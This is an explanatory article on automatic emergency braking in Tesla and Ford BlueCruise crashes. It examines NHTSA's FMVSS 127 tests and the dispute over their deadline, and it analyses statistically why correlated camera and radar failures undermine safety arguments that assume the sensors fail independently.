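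A stopped car in the dark is hard for the driver to recognize, as well as for the camera and radar. The NTSB pointed out that people don't expect one on a nearly empty highway at night, and their main clue that it isn't moving is how quickly it seems to grow. Even so, other drivers in both places managed to swerve.

### What NHTSA and the NTSB asked for

The NTSB asked Ford to keep AEB on whenever BlueCruise is in use, since drivers could switch it off and continue hands-free. That would not have helped here, because neither driver had switched AEB off. The NTSB also found that even the latest versions of BlueCruise would not have prevented the crashes, according to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*.

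A federal standard that NHTSA issued in 2024 may do more. From September 2029, most new cars will have to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, in daylight or darkness. Between 62 and 90 mph, they will only have to start braking. The NTSB calculated that a car that meets the 62 mph requirement would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it braked at the same distance from 74 mph. The San Antonio crash would have been much easier to survive at that speed.

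The NTSB also asked NHTSA to require Level 2 cars to record what their systems were doing, which it first recommended after Williston. It wrote that investigators could not have determined whether BlueCruise was on without Ford's help. The European Union already requires recorders to store the state of safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. NHTSA had planned to consider adding such data to the American rules but dropped the plan in 2025.

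NHTSA has asked Ford for some of the kinds of information it never published from its Autopilot investigation. In a June 2025 letter, *Information Request ID EA25001-01*, the agency requested the total miles driven with BlueCruise on and the engineering justification for any speed above which the car restricts its braking. It also asked how performance changes with the lighting, the obstacle's motion and angle to the car, and whether the obstacle's tail lights or hazard lights are on.

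## Track tests: what the cars did when the obstacle was controlled

On a test track, engineers can repeat a run with the same obstacle and change one condition at a time, such as the light or the obstacle's angle. They also see the runs in which the car stops safely, which crash reports leave out. Tests by NHTSA and the car industry suggest that cars with a camera and a radar usually brake for the back of a vehicle at moderate speed, but not for one crossing their path.

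### Results from model years 2015 to 2025

The newest results are the least detailed. NHTSA described preliminary tests of model year 2025 cars in a press release of November 24, 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The tests were for its New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), which publishes safety information for car buyers. The agency said that automatic emergency braking (AEB) systems "face challenges in consistently avoiding contact in high-speed and low-light scenarios." The release gives no models, speeds or number of runs, so this could mean an occasional light impact at 60 mph or frequent failures at 45 mph.

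NHTSA had sounded more confident in May 2024, when it issued the rule that made AEB compulsory. It wrote in that rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, that many cars of model years 2019 and 2020 had repeatedly avoided the vehicle ahead, even at speeds above those in its existing tests. Both statements can be true, since many cars can do well while others don't. But NHTSA used the 2024 statement to justify a requirement and the later one to justify delaying it, so the test results would be better evidence than either summary.

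The tests closest to the Tesla crashes date from 2016, when NHTSA tested a 2015 Tesla Model S 85D and a 2015 Mercedes C300 on a track shortly after the Williston crash. Each car approached a vehicle that was stopped, moving more slowly or braking. The testers ran each scenario with the driver in full control, with adaptive cruise control on, and with automated steering on as well, for a total of nine combinations per car.

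NHTSA reported that both cars avoided a crash in most of the rear-end scenarios. Cruise control generally braked hard enough that the emergency system did not have to intervene. The testers also used a realistic-looking artificial vehicle in two crossing scenarios. It came straight across from the side in one, as the truck did at Delray Beach, and turned left across the car's path in the other, as at Williston. Neither car responded effectively in either scenario.

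Because the Mercedes failed too, the cause was probably not specific to Tesla. NHTSA did not describe the target as a semitrailer, so the open space under a trailer may not be needed to explain the failure. However, its report does not include speeds or run counts for these tests. "A majority" of the rear-end scenarios could mean 51 percent or 95 percent, and a car that failed to respond "effectively" may still have given a late warning.

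Crash statistics support the good results in rear-end tests. The 2024 rule cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) that AEB cuts front-to-rear crashes by half.

### Why the industry could not validate a crossing test

An earlier project had run into the same problem with crossing vehicles. From 2007 to 2011, the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, an industry research group, developed tests for automatic braking with NHTSA's sponsorship. It validated its tests for rear-end collisions but classed its tests for four other situations as "not validated": a vehicle crossing from the side, a left turn across the path, a head-on approach, and a pole or tree.

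No system responded reliably in those tests, whether it used radar, cameras or both, so the results can't show which system is better. In the crossing test, the systems usually recognized the target "very late or not at all prior to impact," according to the project's final report, which NHTSA quoted.

According to the project's report, the events leading up to such crashes were hard to predict, and braking for them could increase false braking. Suppose a car approaches an intersection at 45 mph while another vehicle approaches from the side at 20 mph, and the two will collide if neither slows down. To avoid the collision with an emergency stop at 0.9 g, the car must start braking about 23 meters before the other vehicle's path. At that moment, the other vehicle is still about 10 meters from the car's path and could stop within 5, so the car may brake for a crash that would not have happened.

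Most drivers in that position stop, so software that brakes hard for every vehicle on such a course will brake unnecessarily at many intersections. If it waits to see whether the other driver stops, it will brake too late. At 65 mph, the car would have to start braking when the other vehicle was still about 15 meters away. Better sensors would measure the other vehicle's position more accurately, but they can't detect what its driver is about to do.

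Poles and trees pose a similar problem. On a bend, a car can point straight at a roadside pole until the driver turns the wheel, so the software has to predict the turn as well as detect the pole.

### What repeated runs can establish

Under the agreement rule, the car could make an emergency stop only if both its camera and radar reported the obstacle, so a successful stop shows more about the sensors than a crash does. If NHTSA's Tesla stopped itself while being driven manually, both sensors had detected the target in time. A stop under cruise control is weaker evidence, because Traffic-Aware Cruise Control may not have needed the same agreement.

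Testing different kinds of obstacle can also reveal a link between camera and radar failures that repeating one test would not. Suppose engineers run 50 rear-end tests and 50 crossing tests, and the camera and radar channels both report the target in every rear-end test and both miss it in every crossing test. Each channel misses 50 targets out of 100. If the misses were independent, both channels would miss the same target in about 25 tests, but here they do so in 50. If the engineers ran only the crossing tests, both channels would fail every time, and the engineers could not tell whether the failures were linked.

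NHTSA's results fit this pattern, but they also fit a pattern in which the radar reported the crossing target and only the camera missed it. NHTSA published nothing that would distinguish the two.

A few runs can reveal an obstacle that a car almost never stops for, but they can't establish that a car is reliable. If a car stops in ten runs out of ten, its true failure rate in that test could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 runs without a failure.

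Engineers can also isolate a cause by changing one feature of the target, such as a pedestrian dummy's clothing, whereas crash investigators can't rerun a crash with a darker trailer or a cloudier sky.

### What the NTSB asked NHTSA to test

After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to expand its NCAP tests to include "common obstacles, such as traffic safety hardware, cross-traffic vehicle profiles" and other shapes found on highways (H-20-1). It also repeated its 2015 recommendation for tests at high speed and with large differences in speed between the car and the obstacle (H-15-4).

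NHTSA (2020) replied in June that it was working on objective, repeatable test methods. In November 2019 it had asked for public comment on nine draft procedures, some of which covered cross traffic and left turns across a car's path. It also mentioned work on pedestrians at night, bicyclists and motorcyclists. It did not mention crash attenuators, like the one hit at Mountain View, or any other traffic hardware. On high speeds, it said only that it expected to finish its research in 2020 and might then consider new test conditions.

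In December 2024, NHTSA added pedestrian AEB, lane keeping assistance and two blind-spot functions to NCAP, and strengthened its tests of existing features. None of the four additions covers crossing trucks or traffic hardware. The changes were due to start with model year 2026, but NHTSA (2025) postponed them by a year.

The 2020 letter also pointed out that limiting Level 2 systems to suitable conditions, as the NTSB wanted, can make them harder to test. If a manufacturer lets the system work only on mapped roads, as Ford does with BlueCruise's hands-free mode, testers can't simply switch it on at a track. They can still test emergency braking there, but may need the manufacturer's help to test the combination of systems that drivers use.

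### The American braking standard

The 2024 rule created Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which applies to cars and light trucks. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR) requires a car to avoid any contact with the vehicle ahead in the following tests.

| Vehicle ahead | Test speed if the driver does not brake | Test speed if the driver brakes |
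|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 to 50 mph | 43 to 62 mph |
| Moving at 12 mph | 25 to 50 mph | 43 to 62 mph |
| Braking at 0.3 to 0.5 g, from 12 to 40 m ahead | 31 or 50 mph | 31 or 50 mph |

The 62 mph limit that most summaries of the standard mention applies only when the driver also brakes, about a second after the warning. For a driver who does nothing, the limit is 50 mph. The NTSB used the 62 mph limit when it estimated that a compliant car at San Antonio would have hit at 39 mph. But the Ford driver did not brake in time, and the same calculation with the 50 mph limit gives an impact at about 55 mph. AEB must also operate at speeds up to 90 mph, but the standard does not test whether it avoids a crash above 62 mph.

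The tests with a vehicle ahead take place only in daylight. AEB must also work in the dark, but only the pedestrian tests check this. According to figures in the NHTSA rule, more than two in five fatal rear-end crashes in which a car or light truck struck another vehicle in 2019 happened in the dark, and about two-thirds happened on roads with speed limits above 50 mph.

In every test with a vehicle ahead, the target faces the same way as the car. The tests include no crossing trailer, attenuator or diagonally parked fire truck, so a car could pass every test and still hit any of the obstacles in the first four Tesla crashes. Rear-end collisions made up only 7 percent of fatal crashes in 2019, while collisions at an angle accounted for 18 percent and collisions with fixed objects for 29 percent. The latter two categories include crossing trucks and highway barriers, though automatic braking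 could not have prevented every crash in them.

The standard lets manufacturers choose their sensors. NHTSA expected most cars to comply through better software, and its cost estimate included adding radar as a second sensor to only 5 percent of new vehicles. A manufacturer could keep a rule like Tesla's that both sensors must agree, if both recognize the back of a car and the pedestrians covered by the standard early enough.

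### Two tests for false braking

The standard also limits false braking. In two tests, the car must not automatically add 0.25 g or more of deceleration to what the driver's own braking produces. One test uses a steel plate, 2.4 by 3.7 meters and 25 millimeters thick, like those road crews lay over trenches. The plate can return a radar echo, but a car can drive over it safely. The *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* from the test-equipment maker 4activeSystems describes the other test, in which the car passes between two vehicles that are outside its path. This checks whether the system can correctly judge how far left or right objects are, which is difficult for a radar with a wide beam.

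Neither test includes bridges or overhead signs, although they are a well-known cause of false braking. The standard's track conditions rule out any overhead structure, so a car could pass both tests and still brake for a bridge. Land Line's *NHTSA* reported that truckers, commenting on a separate proposal for heavy trucks, complained of false braking caused by an overpass's shadow and by guardrails on curves.

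Even a more varied set of tests would give little evidence of how often cars brake falsely on the road. A car that did so once every 10,000 kilometers would annoy its owner about once a year, but it would almost certainly complete a few dozen track runs without braking falsely.

### What a controlled track leaves out

The obstacle has to be soft because some cars will hit it. Engineers use an artificial vehicle that looks like a real one to a camera and returns a similar radar echo. The standard limits surface flutter to 10 millimeters. These rules make the test fair and repeatable, but they also make the target resemble what the camera and radar already recognize. The obstacles in the Tesla crashes were a poor match for the camera's training images, the radar's filters or both.

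The surroundings are also much simpler than a highway's. Apart from the test equipment, the standard allows no vehicle or stationary object within 7.4 meters of either side of the car's path. With no signs, barriers or bridges nearby, radar software can treat a stationary echo as a stopped vehicle with little risk of being wrong. The standard also excludes rain, fog, dirty sensors, driving toward a low sun and slopes steeper than 1 percent, such as the slope of about 2 percent at Williston.

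The test approach gives the sensors plenty of time. In the test with a stopped vehicle, the car drives straight at the target at a steady speed for the last five seconds. At 50 mph, it starts 111 meters away and needs about 28 meters for an emergency stop, which leaves 3.7 seconds to confirm the target. In the two Florida crashes, the software had about one second. NHTSA's Williston report said that most of the Tesla incidents it had reviewed left less than three seconds for the system and the driver to detect the danger and react.

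Testers also measure the car from the outside. The standard defines when the warning and automatic braking begin, and a run fails if the car touches the target. These measurements don't show what the camera or radar reported. A manufacturer could record both channels in every run and count how often they missed the same target. That would be far better evidence about joint failure than any of the crash reports. Neither NHTSA's report on its 2016 tests nor the standard's pass-or-fail result provides such a record.

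The standard does require cars to detect malfunctions, including a blocked sensor, and to alert the driver. This would help if dirt covered the camera, but not if the camera had a clear image and the software failed to recognize a trailer, because nothing would have malfunctioned.

### The dispute over the deadline

Most manufacturers must comply with the rule from September 1, 2029, and small ones a year later. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry trade group, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule in June 2024. That November, NHTSA amended the rule to clarify the warning signals and correct an error in a pedestrian test, but rejected the other requests. The Alliance challenged the rule in a federal appeals court in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum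 and Brown, 2026).

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to September 1, 2031. The 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal, which is open for public comment for 60 days after publication, although the headline of its press release says that the department "extends" the mandate. The proposal would also clarify how far test speeds may vary and add checks that cars can detect malfunctions. As NHTSA described them, these changes would not add a crossing vehicle or a piece of traffic hardware to the tests.

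In a notice quoted by Land Line, NHTSA said it was worried that manufacturers might be unable to certify some cars by 2029 and so could not sell them. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a statement from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calling the extension "an unnecessary delay". The group found the decision hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the introduction of autonomous vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking.

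The Alliance says requiring cars to avoid all contact at up to 62 mph is unrealistic. It warns that cars built to the current standard would brake unpredictably, according to a Reuters report published by Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The objection has some basis in physics. A driver who swerves at 0.5 g needs about 0.9 seconds to move the car 2 meters sideways. An emergency stop from 25 mph can begin 0.6 seconds before impact, when it is already too late to steer clear, but a stop from 50 mph has to begin about 1.3 seconds before impact, when the driver may still be planning to change lanes.

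Tesla said in 2016 that its policy was not to brake while the driver could still steer clear. A car that strictly followed this policy would fail the 50 mph test, however good its sensors were. To pass, it has to brake earlier, so it will sometimes brake when the driver was about to steer around the obstacle. How often that happens depends on how drivers behave on real roads. NHTSA has asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking.

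## What joint failure does to a safety argument that assumes independence

No practical number of track runs can show that a car almost never fails to stop, so engineers often support a safety argument by measuring how often each sensor channel misses an obstacle and multiplying the miss rates to estimate how often all the channels miss it together. This works only if the channels fail independently. If they don't, the true rate can be hundreds of times higher than the estimate, and testing each channel alone won't reveal the error.

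### The contract between perception and braking

The argument usually starts from a kind of contract between two parts of the software. Perception, which turns sensor signals into a list of objects, must report every obstacle in the car's path before the car is within a distance d of it. The planner, which decides when to steer and brake, must then stop the car within that distance:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

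Here v is the car's speed, t is the delay before the brakes take hold, and a is the deceleration. At 33 meters per second with a delay of half a second, the stopping distance d is about 128 meters if the car brakes at 0.5 g and 78 meters at 0.9 g.

No sensor reports every obstacle, so engineers have to set a limit on how often perception may fail. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) sets out a safety argument based on such a limit for automatic braking, with an example target of fewer than one collision per 100,000 kilometers. It combines an estimate from road statistics with one from test drives. If each has a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong and the two are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is just under 5 percent. Independence is a reasonable assumption for these estimates because their data come from different places, but it is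 harder to defend for two sensors pointed at the same truck.

The paper counts approaches to an obstacle rather than camera images. Successive images show almost the same view, so software that rejects a trailer in one image will probably reject it in the next. Treating each image as an independent chance to detect the trailer would therefore understate the risk of missing it throughout an approach. For example, a camera that takes 20 images a second takes 60 during a three-second approach. If the software missed the trailer in one image out of ten, and the misses were independent, it would practically never miss the trailer in all 60.

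### Why engineers multiply miss rates

Suppose, as in the earlier radar example, that a car meets a real obstacle once every 10,000 kilometers. If it is allowed to fail to brake for only one obstacle per 100 million kilometers, perception can miss at most one in 10,000. Demonstrating that directly at the usual 95 percent confidence level takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss, or 300 million kilometers of driving.

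If two channels fail independently and either can trigger the brakes, each can miss one obstacle in 100 and the system will still miss only one in 10,000. Demonstrating a 1 percent miss rate for both channels takes about 370 encounters, or 3.7 million kilometers, which is about 99 percent less driving than demonstrating the one-in-10,000 rate directly.

Assuming independence saves even more testing for cars that drive themselves. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates that directly proving better-than-human perception would take at least 1.5 trillion labeled images, which would cost at least €1.16 trillion to label. In the most favorable case, its formula for two independent subsystems cuts the test data needed by a factor of about 28,700.

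Mobileye, which made the camera chip in the Williston car, published an argument of this kind a year after that crash. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2017) set a target of at most one accident per billion hours of driving from mistakes such as sensing errors. At that rate, someone who drives 300 hours a year would have one such accident every 3.3 million years on average. Confirming the rate directly would take more than a billion hours of test driving.

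They proposed three sensing subsystems instead, each engineered independently and based on a different technology. The car would treat a situation as safe if at least two of the three did, so it would overlook a danger only if two subsystems missed it. For any two subsystems, they assumed:

P(both miss) ≤ c × P(one misses) × P(the other misses)

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" considers three subsystems that decide by majority, so the combined system makes a mistake only when at least two of them do. It assumes that the chance of two subsystems missing the same object is at most c times the product of their separate chances of missing it. If the subsystems are independent, c is 1, and a larger value allows for some dependence. The paper makes the same assumption about false alarms. If each subsystem makes each kind of mistake with probability at most p, the chance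 that the combined system makes either kind is at most 6cp², because there are three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of mistake. With p at one in 100,000 and c at 1, the bound is 0.6 in a billion. The paper concludes that each subsystem would need around 100,000 test examples rather than a billion.

The saving depends on c, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues supported their assumption with reasons rather than measurements. They argued that bad weather affects a camera but hardly affects radar, while stray metal objects confuse radar but not a camera. They conceded that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. But they expected the camera to miss objects in such weather and the lidar to report objects that aren't there, and they analyzed those two kinds of mistake separately. They added that the car would drive slowly in heavy fog,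 so an unnecessary emergency stop would not be dangerous.

These reasons are sensible, but they concern weather and stray reflections, not an obstacle that is unusual for every subsystem, such as the side of a trailer. The test data can't settle the question either. In 100,000 examples, a subsystem with a miss rate of one in 100,000 would miss about one obstacle. Even if c were 225, the chance that two particular subsystems would miss the same obstacle during the test would be only about 0.2 percent. The test would almost certainly show no joint misses, yet the bound on the combined error rate would be 135 times the target.

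In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about separately written programs. They argued that when the required failure rate is extremely low, experiments can't justify assuming that the programs fail independently, and the subjective arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

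### What correlation does to each braking rule

Let C be the camera's miss rate, R the radar's miss rate and J the rate at which both miss the same obstacle. If either channel may trigger the brakes, the car fails to brake only when both miss:

failure rate with either channel = J

If both must agree, as NHTSA documented for Teslas of the Williston era, the car fails to brake when either channel misses. Adding C and R counts the joint misses twice, so they have to be subtracted once:

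failure rate with agreement = C + R − J

The joint miss rate depends on the correlation coefficient ρ, which is 0 if the channels are independent and 1 if they always miss the same obstacles:

J = CR + ρ√(C(1 − C)R(1 − R))

The table applies these formulas to two channels that each miss 1 percent of obstacles.

| Correlation | Fails to brake if either channel is enough | Fails to brake if both must agree |
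|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.89% |
| 0.6 | 0.60% | 1.40% |
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.00% |

If camera and radar misses have a correlation of 0.1, the radar misses about 11 percent of the obstacles that the camera misses, instead of the 1 percent expected if they were independent. A car that can brake on either channel then fails about eleven times as often. Under the agreement rule, where the car brakes only if both channels detect the obstacle, the same correlation lowers the failure rate by about 5 percent, because more of the misses fall on the same obstacles.

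The car that brakes only when the camera and radar agree fails on about one obstacle in 50, even when the two sensors fail independently. The Williston-era rule could therefore lead to crashes without braking even if the sensors' failures were uncorrelated.

The agreement rule does rely on independence to prevent false braking. In the earlier example, the radar wrongly flagged 10,000 harmless objects and the camera wrongly confirmed 1 percent of them, so the car braked falsely 100 times. Suppose instead that 1,000 of the flagged objects are bridges whose shadows fool the camera half the time. The camera then confirms 500 bridges and about 90 other objects, so the car brakes falsely nearly six times as often. The choice between the rules therefore also determines which kind of shared error does the most damage.

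### How rare hard scenes create correlation

Two channels can have strongly correlated failures without affecting each other, as long as some scenes are hard for both. Suppose a car meets a million obstacles, 1,000 of them in hard scenes, where each channel misses 90 percent of obstacles. In all other scenes, each channel misses 0.1 percent. Suppose also that the channels fail independently within each kind of scene.

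| | Hard scenes | Ordinary scenes | All scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Camera misses | 900 | 999 | 1,899 |
| Radar misses | 900 | 999 | 1,899 |
| Both miss | 810 | 1 | 811 |

Each channel misses about 0.19 percent of all obstacles. Assuming independence and multiplying the two rates gives 3.6 joint misses per million obstacles. The actual number is 811, about 225 times as many, and all but one occur in the hard scenes. The correlation coefficient between the two channels' misses is about 0.43.

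A small test program could easily fail to reveal the problem, because 1,000 randomly chosen encounters have a 37 percent chance of including no hard scene. Engineers who saw none would probably estimate each sensor's miss rate at about 0.1 percent and, assuming independence, predict one joint miss in a million encounters.

In this example, halving the miss rates in ordinary scenes, where the car meets nearly all its obstacles, would prevent about one of the 811 joint misses, while halving the number of hard scenes would prevent about 405. Adding a third channel that also missed 90 percent of obstacles in hard scenes would still leave 729 joint misses. If the third channel instead missed the same 0.19 percent in every kind of scene, one or two would remain.

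### What researchers learned from redundant software

Software engineers studied this problem decades before cars had automatic braking. They hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and taking a vote among the outputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed why versions written by independent teams don't necessarily fail independently.

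They in effect defined the difficulty of an input as the share of all programs the teams might write that would fail on it. The chance that two randomly chosen programs both fail is the average of the squared difficulty, which equals the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. Programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. In the hard-scene example, the squared average accounts for 3.6 joint misses in a million, and the variance accounts for the other 807.

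Eckhardt and Lee illustrated the point with two coins. Each coin has a 40 percent chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60 percent chance under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26 percent of the time, rather than the 25 percent expected if they were independent. The excess is small because the conditions differ little, whereas a channel's miss rate might be hundreds of times higher for an unusual obstacle than for the back of a car.

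Voting can even do worse than a single program on a difficult input. If most programs fail on it, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. In the hard scenes above, a vote that needed two of three channels to report the obstacle would miss 97 percent of obstacles, compared with 90 percent for a single channel.

Eckhardt and Lee also questioned whether a single correlation coefficient can describe failures whose likelihood varies from input to input. In the example, the coefficient of 0.43 doesn't show that nearly all the joint misses come from one scene in a thousand.

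Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version ran on the same million random test cases. The versions were very reliable, and six never failed.

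More than one version failed in 1,255 of the test cases. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such cases. The gap was about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. In two test cases, eight versions failed together.

Many of the shared errors came from the problem itself. One task was to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which programmers could do by checking the angle at one of them. More than one programmer remembered that the angle could be 180 degrees but forgot that it could also be zero, or the reverse. Because of this oversight, one version failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, always when the first failed too.

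Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result applied to one small program and might not extend to others. They also said the method could still be worthwhile, although it might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. Some supporters of the method criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the pair accused these critics of misstating what the experiment involved.

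Redundant hardware channels can also fail together. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes the beta factor, the probability that a failure in one channel comes with failures in the others from a common cause. In the published data he cites, it ranges from 0.07 to 0.4. In the hard-scene example, the radar misses 43 percent of the obstacles the camera misses, just above that range. The example's invented numbers are therefore pessimistic but not absurd, though we can't infer the figure for a car's sensors from data on hardware components.

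### Does different physics make failures independent?

A defender of the multiplication could object that a camera and a radar have much less in common than two programs written to the same specification. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. An input can then be difficult for one method and easy for another. As Littlewood explains, the joint failure rate becomes:

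joint failure rate = product of the average failure rates + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than independence would predict.

So the objection could be right. Suppose the camera and radar each have 1,000 hard scenes in a million, as before, but no scene is hard for both. The camera's hard scenes have low sun, and the radar's have metal clutter. Both then miss the same obstacle about 2.8 times in a million, fewer than the 3.6 we get by multiplying their miss rates.

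This advantage disappears if just one of each channel's 1,000 hard scenes is also hard for the other, because the joint miss rate then rises to the product of their separate miss rates. If they share ten, it is about three times that product. A safety argument that relies on the channels' different physics therefore has to show that they share almost none of their hard scenes.

Cameras and radar work on different physical principles, so there is good reason to expect that they will seldom fail together in glare, darkness or rain. There is less reason to expect this with a crossing trailer. According to NHTSA, neither subsystem was suited to that situation, because engineers had designed both for rear-end collisions. The camera and the radar have trouble with the trailer for physically unrelated reasons, but the same truck causes both problems at once. Both sensors can also fail together when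 another vehicle hides a stopped car from them.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which classifies camera, lidar and radar faults, notes that fusion software often assumes the sensors degrade independently. It considers this reasonable for isolated environmental conditions, such as sunlight that blinds a camera while the radar still measures distance. The assumption can fail when software faults, such as frozen images or delays, corrupt the data after the sensors collect it but before fusion. It can also fail when the calibration that aligns the sensors with one another is off. Each sensor can then appear healthy while the system places their detections of the same truck in different positions.

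*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) makes a related objection to systems that merge all their sensors into one picture of the road, which is that the sensors may overlap but aren't independent. It favors separate channels, each able to keep the car safe without the other. Separating them would prevent a mistake in the fusion software from disabling both, but it would not help with an obstacle that neither channel was designed well enough to recognize.

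Gottschalk and colleagues tried to make neural networks fail independently and found it difficult. They trained networks to recognize handwritten characters and small photographs, varying the training data, the network design and the starting values. Even among the most diverse networks, errors had a correlation near 0.6. Training networks specifically to fail on different images could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate.

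They also imitated different sensors by giving each network a different two-dimensional view of the same three-dimensional digit. This reduced the correlation more, but not enough to cut the required test data as much as independent subsystems would. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, and views of a digit differ much less than a camera image and a radar echo do. The experiment is weak evidence of how large the correlation is in a car, but it is a good reason not to assume that the correlation is zero.

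### Why crashes can't reveal the correlation

If either channel can trigger the brakes, a crash without braking implies that both channels failed to detect the obstacle in time, provided that the brakes worked and nothing overrode them. This holds even if the channels fail independently. An investigator who found joint failure in all ten of ten such crashes would therefore learn how the car combines its sensors, but not whether their failures are correlated.

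The next table shows what happens to 10,000 obstacles when each channel misses 1 percent.

| | Independent | Correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both report the obstacle | 9,801 | 9,811 |
| Only the camera misses it | 99 | 89 |
| Only the radar misses it | 99 | 89 |
| Both miss it | 1 | 11 |

If a car can brake on either channel, its crash records contain only cases where both channels missed the obstacle, which are the bottom row of the table. With a correlation of 0.1, there are eleven times as many of these cases as there would be if the channels failed independently. But an investigator who has only the crash records can't tell whether the count is higher than independence predicts without knowing how many obstacles the cars met and how often each channel missed one.

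Under the agreement rule, the file contains cases from the bottom three rows. If the cars had logged each channel separately, an investigator would find that, with independent channels, both failed in 0.5 percent of those cases, and with a correlation of 0.1, both failed in about 6 percent. Finding 6 percent would not establish correlation, because independent channels that each missed 11 percent of obstacles would produce about the same figure. To tell the two explanations apart, the investigator needs the top row, the encounters in which both channels worked and nobody filed a report.

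Crash files also leave out obstacles that the camera and radar both missed but the driver braked for in time, so they overrepresent obstacles that drivers find difficult too.

### Records that would reveal it

The most useful record would list the objects that the camera and radar each reported before fusion, for every approach to an obstacle and not only for crashes. It should include the radar echoes and camera candidates that the software rejected, with the reasons, so that engineers could tell whether a sensor received no signal or the software discarded one. It should also describe the scene, including the light and the obstacle's type, angle and motion, so that engineers could check whether the cases where both sensors missed an obstacle cluster in a few kinds of scene.

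The amount of data needed can be practical to collect. With the miss rates in the last table, 10,000 encounters would usually be enough to distinguish 1 joint miss from 11. At one obstacle per 10,000 kilometers, that is 100 million kilometers of driving. The 43,781 Teslas in NHTSA's investigation of the Williston crash would have covered that distance if each had driven about 2,300 kilometers.

When only one channel reports an obstacle, engineers can see from the disagreement that either channel may be wrong. If both miss it, the log looks the same as it would on an empty road, so engineers need another way to learn that the obstacle was there, such as an additional sensor on test cars, people who label the video afterward, or the driver's braking.

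*Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors Considering Dependent Failures* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) estimates how much test driving engineers would need to assess sensors whose errors are not independent. The paper simplifies fusion to a majority vote, which fails when more than half the sensors make an unacceptable error. It finds that assessing such a system from test drives is feasible if the dependence is weak, which leaves open how to establish that it is weak.

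Kryda, Qiu and colleagues tried to estimate sensors' reliability without a separate source of truth in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (2023). They divided the surroundings into places where each sensor did or did not report an object, then applied a statistical model. On data from the driverless taxi company Waymo, the estimates came close to the correct values but were not robust to changes in the method's settings. In a project from 2020 to 2022, researchers at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU) worked on a mathematical model that includes both bursts of errors in one sensor and dependence between two sensors.

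This research provides methods but no number for the cars that crashed. Tesla may have been able to calculate one from its fleet's data, but no public document gives one.

### The reply that nobody promised independence

Tesla could fairly object that it never promised a rate of one failure in a billion hours, as the warnings in its manual show. NHTSA wrote that automatic braking systems "may not always detect threats" and that drivers should never wait for them to act. It also described cut-ins, cut-outs and crossing vehicles as beyond the Level 1 and Level 2 technology of the time.

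The objection is stronger for convenience systems such as cruise control and Autosteer than for safety systems such as automatic emergency braking. Even for emergency braking, a manufacturer can legitimately limit what it promises to cover, for example to the backs of vehicles in the car's lane. In the hard-scene example, excluding the hard scenes would remove 810 of the 811 joint misses from the calculation. The car would still meet those obstacles on the road, so the manufacturer would have to keep it away from places where they are common or rely on the driver to deal with them.

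Relying on the driver leads back to multiplication:

crash rate = rate at which the automation fails × rate at which drivers fail when the automation has failed

The second factor is the driver's miss rate on the obstacles that the automation misses, which may differ from the driver's average miss rate. Suppose the automation fails on 199 obstacles in 10,000, as it does under the agreement rule with independent channels, and drivers miss 1 percent of obstacles on average. If the two kinds of failure were independent, there would be about two crashes. If drivers missed a fifth of the obstacles that the automation missed, there would be about 40. A car stopped on a highway at night, as in the two Ford crashes, could make both failures more likely.

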